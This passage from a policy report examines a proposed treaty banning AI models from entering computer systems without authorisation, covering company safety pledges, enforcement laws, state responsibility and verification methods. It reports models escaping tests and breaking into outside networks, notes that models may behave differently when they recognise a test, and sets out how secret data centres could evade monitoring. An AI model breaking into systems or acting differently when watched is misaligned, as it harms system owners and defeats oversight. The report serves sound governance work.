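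The company promises to stop, but it sets the thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The text also allows the company's approach to "evolve", provided the company publishes its reasons.

Under another passage, which could help a treaty more, a company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that its home government has joined. If the United States joined a red lines treaty, American companies that signed the commitments would already have promised to align their thresholds with it. Nobody could enforce that promise in court, but it would weaken any complaint that the treaty imposed rules on them from outside.

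The Seoul text covers only severe risks, so a model that entered a small firm's server and read its invoices would probably not reach any company's threshold.

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes much closer to the rule on computer systems. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

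1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
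4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company resolves the issues they raise.

Infosecurity Magazine links the clause on hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The clause is the closest thing to a shared promise by leading American developers that their models will not break into other people's systems.

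However, "unintended" does not mean the same as "unauthorised". If a customer tells a model to break into a competitor's network and the model obeys, the customer intended the break-in but the competitor did not authorise it. In December the White House changed the wording again, to models that access systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A developer that knew its model often broke into systems could argue that the next break-in was expected. A treaty should keep the idea behind the clause but replace "unintended" and "unexpected" with "without authorisation".

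The Accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit points out. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to its own text, turning these steps into law may make sense.

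The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
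| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee to check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, so the industry will strongly influence what the auditors look for.

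#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November, also known as the Paris Declaration, gives developers and governments separate tasks. The text published by Government.nl divides them roughly as follows:

| Developers | Governments | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
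| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format |
| Build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | | Share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents |

The developers' promise to be able to shut down a model applies during training and internal use, which the EU AI Act largely does not cover. In the 2026 incidents, a developer that had noticed its model inside another company's system would have needed that ability. But a developer could keep the promise and still fail to prevent its model from entering the system.

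Governments only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks and do not promise to pass any. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, thinks it is too weak to be effective. Google and Meta did not sign.

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

The best evidence comes from eight older commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on about 76% of the scores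 and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the correct one must be 17%. The commitment has three indicators and no company met them all, so even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would have been about 21%.

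A zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise. Some companies may have had good security without disclosing it, and they had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because many had no models that generate either and passed automatically. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies ignored them. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are more precise, suit each company's role and include a way for the public to verify them.

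The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published the frameworks they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), has also signed the Global Call.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

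These are low marks against a demanding standard, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Some of the detailed findings matter more for a treaty:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development.
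- Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' safeguards, with OpenAI's 30% the highest score.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The third finding applies directly to unauthorised entry. Most frameworks treat hacking mainly as something criminals might do with a model, so they contain much less about a model that breaks into a system without being told to.

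### How safety frameworks have changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Few companies published a log of changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was sensibly correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

Several of the most important revisions concern what a company will do if its rivals are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

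Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic had made that commitment in the first version, in 2023. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

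That argument is reasonable for a single company in a market without common rules. But one of the clearest promises to pause lasted less than three years and ended without any government's consent. The Seoul commitments did not prevent this, because they let a company change its approach if it explains why.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since introduced safety cases and extra reviews, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause shows that a company can stop without a law forcing it to, but OpenAI itself decided both to stop and to restart.

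### Legal routes from a promise to a duty

A government can make a company's commitment enforceable without writing all the technical rules itself. The ways to do this differ mainly in how much the company decides.

#### Laws that make companies publish and follow a policy

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Departing from the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

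New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

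Under these laws, a company can no longer publish a policy and quietly ignore it. But a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. The fines are also small for a large company. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would lose 0.0025% of it to a $1 million fine, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3% for neglecting its duties.

The break-ins of 2026 show another limit. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most of its reporting categories require physical injury or harm on that scale. A developer would probably not have to report a break-in in which its model only read a company's files. The developer could still face a penalty if it had promised in its framework to isolate hacking tests from the internet and failed to do so.

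American consumer law already makes some company commitments enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and it could in principle do the same with a safety policy. This would require no new statute, but the agency would have to choose to bring a case.

#### Audits

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

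Under the White House Accord, a company that disliked its auditor's findings could end the arrangement without breaking any law, whereas an audit law would still require it to have an audit. But an audit law is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that followed a weak framework will pass.

#### Codes and procurement

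A code of practice can serve as evidence of compliance, as the EU's code does for general-purpose AI models. This allows some flexibility while keeping the duty mandatory.

Governments can also write a company's commitments into procurement contracts. A health service might buy a model only if the developer agrees to keep its hacking tests offline and to report every break-in. If the developer fails to do so, the buyer can end the contract or claim damages. Procurement can be faster than legislation, but it reaches only companies that want government business, and the government can waive its own terms, so it is more useful as a supplement to a treaty than as a replacement.

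#### A duty to legislate

The most complete route is for a treaty to require each party to prohibit the conduct, give a regulator the power to act, and set effective penalties. Each state can then carry out these duties through whatever frameworks, audits and codes suit its legal system.

Some developers would accept part of this. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework built on recent and pending state laws, which it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A federal law would make American ratification easier, because the federal government could then answer for one set of rules instead of several. But if Congress only copied the state laws, the United States would have an enforceable duty to publish policies and still no ban on unauthorised entry.

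### When a state answers for a company's conduct

A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. The general rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under the Articles, a state breaches international law if conduct is attributable to it and violates one of its obligations.

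The conduct of a state's organs is attributable to the state, even when they exceed their instructions (Articles 4 and 7). So is the conduct of a private company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). The control must be close. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred. Licensing an AI developer or buying its products would therefore not be enough to make the developer's conduct attributable to the state.

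#### What due diligence adds

A due diligence duty partly fills this gap by making the state responsible for failing to take reasonable measures against the company's act, though not for the act itself.

The Court applied this distinction in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide at Srebrenica, because the killings were not attributable to it. But it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to restrain them. A state in that position must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed.

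In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pollution of a shared river, the International Court of Justice explained that due diligence requires states not only to adopt rules but also to enforce them vigilantly against private operators. A year later, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard can become stricter as knowledge improves, and that riskier activities require more care.

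Before the summer of 2026, a government could plausibly have said that it did not expect AI models to escape from tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have since all reported such incidents, so a government that never asked its developers whether their test environments were isolated would find that excuse hard to maintain.

#### Why the treaty should state the duty

A general version of the duty already exists. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. But governments disagree about whether this binds them as law when the harm comes through computer networks, and the UN's 2015 norms on the subject are voluntary. The duty also covers only what a state knows about, and developers may discover a break-in months after it happened, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident.

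An express duty in the treaty would avoid both arguments. It could apply to every entry from a party's jurisdiction and require the party to look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them.

| Situation | Would the state answer for it? |
|---|---|
| A ministry instructs a developer to break into a foreign network | Yes, because the developer acts on its instructions |
| The UK AI Security Institute runs a test in which a model enters an outsider's system | Probably, because the institute is part of the government |
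| A private developer's model enters a foreign company despite competent regulation | No |
| The same happens after the regulator ignored repeated warnings | Yes under an express due diligence duty; open to dispute under existing law |
| A state has ratified the treaty but never passed the ban | Yes, even if no model has entered anything |

In the third case, the state did what the treaty required, so the foreign company might get no compensation from the state and would have to sue the developer instead. The Paris Call's passage on responsibility for cross-border damage addresses this problem, but only for large-scale damage. A treaty could go further by requiring each party to let foreign victims sue in its courts.

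### Problems with building on company promises

#### Thresholds that differ between companies

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call still contained no shared thresholds. One company might therefore accept a capability that would make another stop.

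Every unauthorised entry is a breach, so the prohibition on it needs no threshold. The treaty's testing annex should, however, set one for the duty to show adequate safeguards beforehand. For example, the annex could define 50 practice networks and apply the duty to any model that enters five of them without human help. Technical experts would choose the figures. Companies could adopt a lower threshold but not a higher one.

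#### Policies that companies can rewrite

SB 53 requires a company to explain changes to its policy, and publicity may deter the worst ones, but the revised policy still takes effect.

A ban on all revisions would be worse, since companies would promise as little as possible and could not correct mistakes. It would be better to set a legal minimum that no company policy can go below, and to require notice of any change that weakens a promise above that minimum. For example, a developer that had promised to let outside experts inspect its test environments might have to tell the regulator 60 days before ending the inspections. If the treaty required those environments to be isolated, the developer could never stop isolating them. Models already in training should remain under the old policy, so that a company cannot relax a rule just as a model is about to break it.

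#### Exceptions for what rivals do

The case for these exceptions is that a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But each company can then use another's conduct to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

A treaty removes most of the need for an exception, because a company whose rival breaks the rules can complain to the rival's regulator. Drafters should therefore state that a competitor's breach does not excuse a company's own. If developers outside the treaty gained a serious advantage, the parties could vote to adjust the safeguards duty for everyone, but no company should be able to adjust it alone.

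The argument for an exception is especially weak for the prohibition. If one developer's model breaks into a hospital, its rivals still have no reason to let their own models do the same.

#### Companies that never signed

If an agreement enforced only the promises each company had made, a developer could avoid it by not making any. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments.

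National law should therefore apply to anyone who builds or runs a model, whether or not they have signed anything. Revenue thresholds, such as the $500 million in New York's law, are sensible for paperwork because a small firm may not be able to afford annual audits. The ban itself should have no threshold, since a start-up's model can do as much damage inside a company's network as a large developer's.

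#### Developers in states outside the treaty

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, but a member state can regulate what happens in its own territory. It could require a foreign developer that offers a model there to appoint a local representative, as the EU AI Act already does for general-purpose models. It could also require the developer to give the regulator a binding commitment that the model will not enter computer systems without authorisation.

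Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because anyone can download one and run it without dealing with the developer. States must then rely on the duty on operators. If a Canadian company ran a Chinese open-weight model that broke into a supplier's database, Canada could penalise the Canadian company. Canada could do little about a model running in a non-member state, and nor could any rule based on company promises.

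#### Governments that oppose a company's limits

A government may also want a company to promise less. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

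The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

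The government has a serious argument, since elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should normally decide how an army uses its equipment. But this is also a reason to put such limits in a treaty, because states would have agreed to them. A company can lose the contract over its promise, and the government can then turn to a competitor that has made none.

The majority of the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could also affect other developers. The Paris Call asks developers to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and one that honours that promise might look less reliable to a defence ministry.

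The best remedy is a clause that protects companies from punishment for doing what the treaty requires. Under the rule on computer systems, a government could not then blacklist a developer because its model would not enter a civilian company's network without permission. For military use, the ministry could hold the shutdown controls itself. The clause would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because a ban on unauthorised entry does not cover autonomous weapons or surveillance.

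### Sample duties for unauthorised entry

The following text would add these remedies to the ban that each party must enact:

> 1. Each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent, detect and investigate unauthorised entry by AI models from within its jurisdiction, and shall provide effective penalties.
> 2. Each party shall require the developer of any model above the threshold in the testing annex to publish a safety framework that meets the annex's requirements, follow it, and give the regulator 60 days' notice before weakening it. A weakened framework must still meet those requirements.
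> 3. A breach by a competitor does not excuse a breach by a developer or operator.
> 4. No party may penalise a developer for refusing to let a model do what this treaty prohibits, or for maintaining a safeguard that this treaty requires.

Paragraph 1 would make a government responsible if its regulator never investigates. Paragraph 2 uses the frameworks that companies already have, so most large developers would be revising an existing document.

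Governments are most likely to resist paragraph 4. If the treaty exempted intelligence agencies, a developer that refused to help one of them break into a foreign network would have no protection, because the treaty would not prohibit the operation. Without the exemption, the paragraph would protect the developer, but the United States and China would be much less likely to join.

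## Checking whether states and companies comply

Under a red lines treaty, developers would answer to a national regulator, and each government would answer to the other parties. Verification, the process by which parties check each other's compliance, therefore has to cover whether companies obey their national law, whether governments enforce that law honestly, and whether governments are running secret programmes themselves.

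### Why the two questions need different evidence

A regulator has the legal power to demand a company's records, question its staff, test its models and fine anyone who refuses. The company may still hide a break-in or fail to notice one, but it cannot lawfully deny the regulator access.

Nobody has that power over a state. The government controls the regulator, the police and access to every data centre, so other parties can't tell from a regulator's reassuring letter whether the government is honest. They need evidence that the government would find hard to fake.

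A government that neglects enforcement is also easier to catch than one that runs a secret programme, because the secret programme doesn't leave the same evidence. If a regulator never opens a case after well-known break-ins, reviewers can find that out from public records and interviews, as OECD peer reviewers do for bribery.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company obey national law? | Incident reports, test records, tests of its models | The company may not have noticed a breach |
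| Does a state enforce the treaty? | The regulator's case files, staffing and penalties | The government chooses which files to show |
| Is a state running a secret programme? | Missing chips, hidden data centres, whistleblowers, intelligence | Small programmes leave few traces |

### How researchers have studied verification

Most technical work on AI verification concerns the third question and focuses on large amounts of computing power. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They started from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and looked for ways to defeat each verification method they considered.

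They conclude that a verifier must confirm four things:

1. Companies ran the computations they declared.
2. Those computations followed the rules.
3. Nobody used a declared data centre for something undeclared.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre.

A state or company that wants to cheat will do so where the weakest of these checks applies. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, a careful cheat faces about a 20% risk of being caught.

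Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion despite deliberately making pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after those five years.

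### The main methods

#### Declarations

Each party lists its large data centres, the chips in them, who owns the chips and what the owners use them for. The list alone does not detect violations, but inspectors can check it against what they find. Leaving a large data centre off the list is a breach, whatever its owner was doing there.

A list of owners and locations reveals fairly little, but a full account of use could include a model's weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose technology that would let a verifier run agreed tests on this material without being able to read it.

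#### Monitoring chips and data centres

Chips are easier to keep track of than buildings because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

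A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers at known locations send it a signal, and the time it takes to reply sets a maximum distance between it and each server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted that key could make another device reply in its place.

This monitoring exposes few secrets, but it shows only where chips are, not what they compute. Governments can practise verification through export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established. Comparing a buyer's declared use of chips with its line of business is not invasive, whereas auditing the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers would be new and relatively invasive.

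#### Inspections

Inspectors visit a declared site, count the chips and install tamper-evident cameras. They can examine a random sample of the chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 30 chips chosen at random from the declared list, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. This works only if the chips have identifiers that are hard to fake, which ordinary serial numbers are not.

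Hosts of inspections worry mainly that inspectors might steal technology or plant a device. In nuclear arms control, hosts reduce this risk by accompanying inspectors throughout the visit. Inspecting declared sites requires no new technology, but to inspect an undeclared site, inspectors must first find out where it is.

#### Checks on what computation was run

A data centre can contain exactly the declared chips and still use them for a forbidden purpose. One way to check is to repeat part of the work:

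1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used.
2. The verifier chooses a few intervals at random.
3. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the training between one saved copy and the next.
4. If the result does not approximately match the developer's copy, the declaration was probably false.

The verifier must then check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A developer could declare 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier would have to work out whether the extra operations were harmless repetition or another project.

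Security features inside the chips could record the chips' activity directly, which would give the clearest view. But Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand an attack by a government. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. If the features on existing chips proved inadequate, replacing just four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

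The alternative is to attach separate devices, such as power meters or equipment that reads the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them after only several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, which seems more realistic for a demanding treaty. They expect that precise checks could need a sensor for nearly every chip, and that the best network devices would require manufacturers to redesign neighbouring hardware.

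All these checks come close to a developer's most sensitive information, so they are useful only if both sides trust the equipment.

#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Inspectors could interview staff regularly and in private, and a whistleblower programme could offer anonymity and rewards. To protect trade secrets, the parties could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions.

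These methods can uncover almost any kind of violation, including attempts to defeat the technical checks. But a government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

#### Intelligence

States can use spies, intercepted communications, satellites and financial records without the other side's cooperation. National intelligence agencies have often told the IAEA about violations that it had not found. But an agency may refuse to reveal its sources, so other parties cannot easily judge whether an accusation is true. Smaller states would depend on what larger ones chose to share.

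#### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce each method:

| Method | Estimated time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Finding chips that owners do not declare |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and other human sources | Under 1 year | Staff may stay silent |
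| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under 2 years | Governments must admit foreign monitors |
| Chips that prove their location | 2–4 years | Protecting each chip's secret key |
| Repeating part of a training run | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, and they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also count the time from the start of a serious effort, so the two years since they wrote may not have brought the methods any closer. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered the main proposals for tracking and monitoring chips unfinished.

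### A worked example: training with 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer declares a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses it for a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

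If the cluster is declared, the verifier can check how its owner used those 29 days. A trusted data centre with 1,000 of the same chips could repeat 1% of the training in about three days.

The same percentage error matters more as clusters grow. If a developer declared 100,000 chips and the verifier could account for their use only to within 10%, the developer could hide the work of 10,000 chips, which is enough for a run of 10^25 operations every month.

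Now suppose a government wants to carry out the same training secretly and spreads the chips over several undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what each size of site would look like:

| Sites | Chips at each | Power at each | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
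| 100 | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The training would still take 29 days if the sites worked together perfectly. If slow connections between them reduced the speed by a fifth, it would take about 36 days, which is a small delay in exchange for secrecy.

Satellites can usually find a single large data centre but would probably miss smaller ones. The evidence for where this limit falls is thin, as it comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records have a similar limit because small sites are hard to tell apart from ordinary businesses. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest sites.

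A government could also try to hide data centers underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers detecting them by heat, sound and sight. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build underwater, so a contractor's staff might reveal the project.

Splitting the cluster does not reduce the number of chips, so a register that follows chips from the factory can show that 10,000 are missing whether they are in one building or a hundred. More sites also mean more technicians and suppliers who might talk. Chip records and human sources therefore become more important than satellites as sites shrink. But 10,000 chips are about 1% of the million or so that may already be unaccounted for, so a new register could not rule out a secret run of this size.

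A stricter treaty could also forbid small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training above 10^24 operations and requiring monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. At the speed in this example, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but they could run an already trained model.

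### Why compute monitoring says little about break-ins

Unauthorised entry into computer systems needs very little computing power. A single server with eight H100s can run many capable models, and a break-in may take only hours. Baker and colleagues limit their study to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and they accept that an advanced model could be dangerous on a much smaller scale.

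A model that tests a hospital's network with permission performs similar calculations to one that breaks into it. Whether the entry is lawful depends on the hospital's consent, which a power meter cannot measure. An inspector could confirm the number of chips, the length of the training and the identity of the model without learning whether the model had ever entered another organisation's system.

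Compute records could still help regulators to select models for testing, and they might show which model was running when a break-in occurred.

State hacking is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements to limit the creation of cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret and victims often cannot tell who attacked them. Exempting intelligence agencies from the treaty would remove the need to inspect them, but it would also let a government deflect questions about hacking by a company by claiming that it was a secret state operation. Drafters could require a minister to certify any such claim in writing to the other parties, which few governments would want to do if the target were, for example, a hospital in a friendly country.

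### Evidence that a model has broken in

#### Incident reports

An incident report should identify the model, the system it entered, the time, the access it gained and how the developer found out. The report is much more useful if somebody can compare it with the victim's account. The developer and the victim would each report to their own regulator, and a treaty body would match the two reports. If only the victim reported the entry, the developer either concealed it or failed to notice it.

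The number of incident reports is a poor measure of compliance because it depends on how thoroughly companies search. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one of its four incidents. Inspectors should therefore question a country that has several leading developers but no reports. They could ask how many records each developer searched, which methods it used, and whether those methods would have found the incidents already known.

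A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies an incentive not to look, so the treaty should combine it with a separate duty to search.

#### Logs

Logs record what a model did and which systems it contacted. They can show whether it got past an access control, and a letter or contract can then show whether the system's owner had agreed. Developers need to keep logs long enough for incidents to be discovered. Anthropic found its January incident only after the end of July, so deleting logs after six months might have destroyed the evidence.

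A dishonest developer could alter its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that could make this harder by creating a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An altered record would not match the fingerprint.

The proposal is meant to verify how declared chips are used, but it would also work quite well for detecting break-ins, since a model that attacks an outside system normally has to use the same connection. It would not cover hidden data centres, and someone would still have to read the records and decide whether the model had permission.

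#### Tests of the model

Regulators can test whether a model breaks into systems when it has the opportunity. They first need to know that they are testing the model the developer releases, because a developer could submit a safer one. Scher and Thiergart describe how a secure part of the chip could compute a fingerprint of the model during the test and again after release, and they estimate that introducing this would take one to four years. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

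A more basic difficulty is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and some of Anthropic's newer models can recognise one. Repeated break-ins during realistic tests are good evidence that a model needs stronger safeguards, but a test without break-ins is much weaker evidence that the model will never break in. Testers should also isolate their own equipment, because the inspection itself could cause an incident.

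### Who could do the work

#### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers over companies and would be a good national-level regulator for the EU. But its powers come from the EU AI Act, so it may be unable to investigate tests before release, and it has no authority to check whether the American or Chinese government is enforcing a treaty. It would therefore be poorly suited to inspecting compliance outside the EU.

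#### The network of AI institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has technical experts and experience of joint testing, but it has no power to enter a company or a data centre. Its members rely mainly on agreements with developers, and China is not a member. Because the institutes belong to governments, they may not judge their own governments' conduct impartially. The British institute, for example, would have to stand aside from any inquiry into its own test of Claude Mythos 5.

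The network could still develop common tests for break-ins, so that a result in Japan meant the same as a result in Canada.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

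OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

These arrangements improve on 2025, when no company promised in its safety framework to let outside evaluators report without interference. People who work inside a company can notice problems that it has not thought to disclose, such as an overly narrow search of test records. Their presence is probably more useful for detecting unauthorised entry than any amount of chip monitoring.

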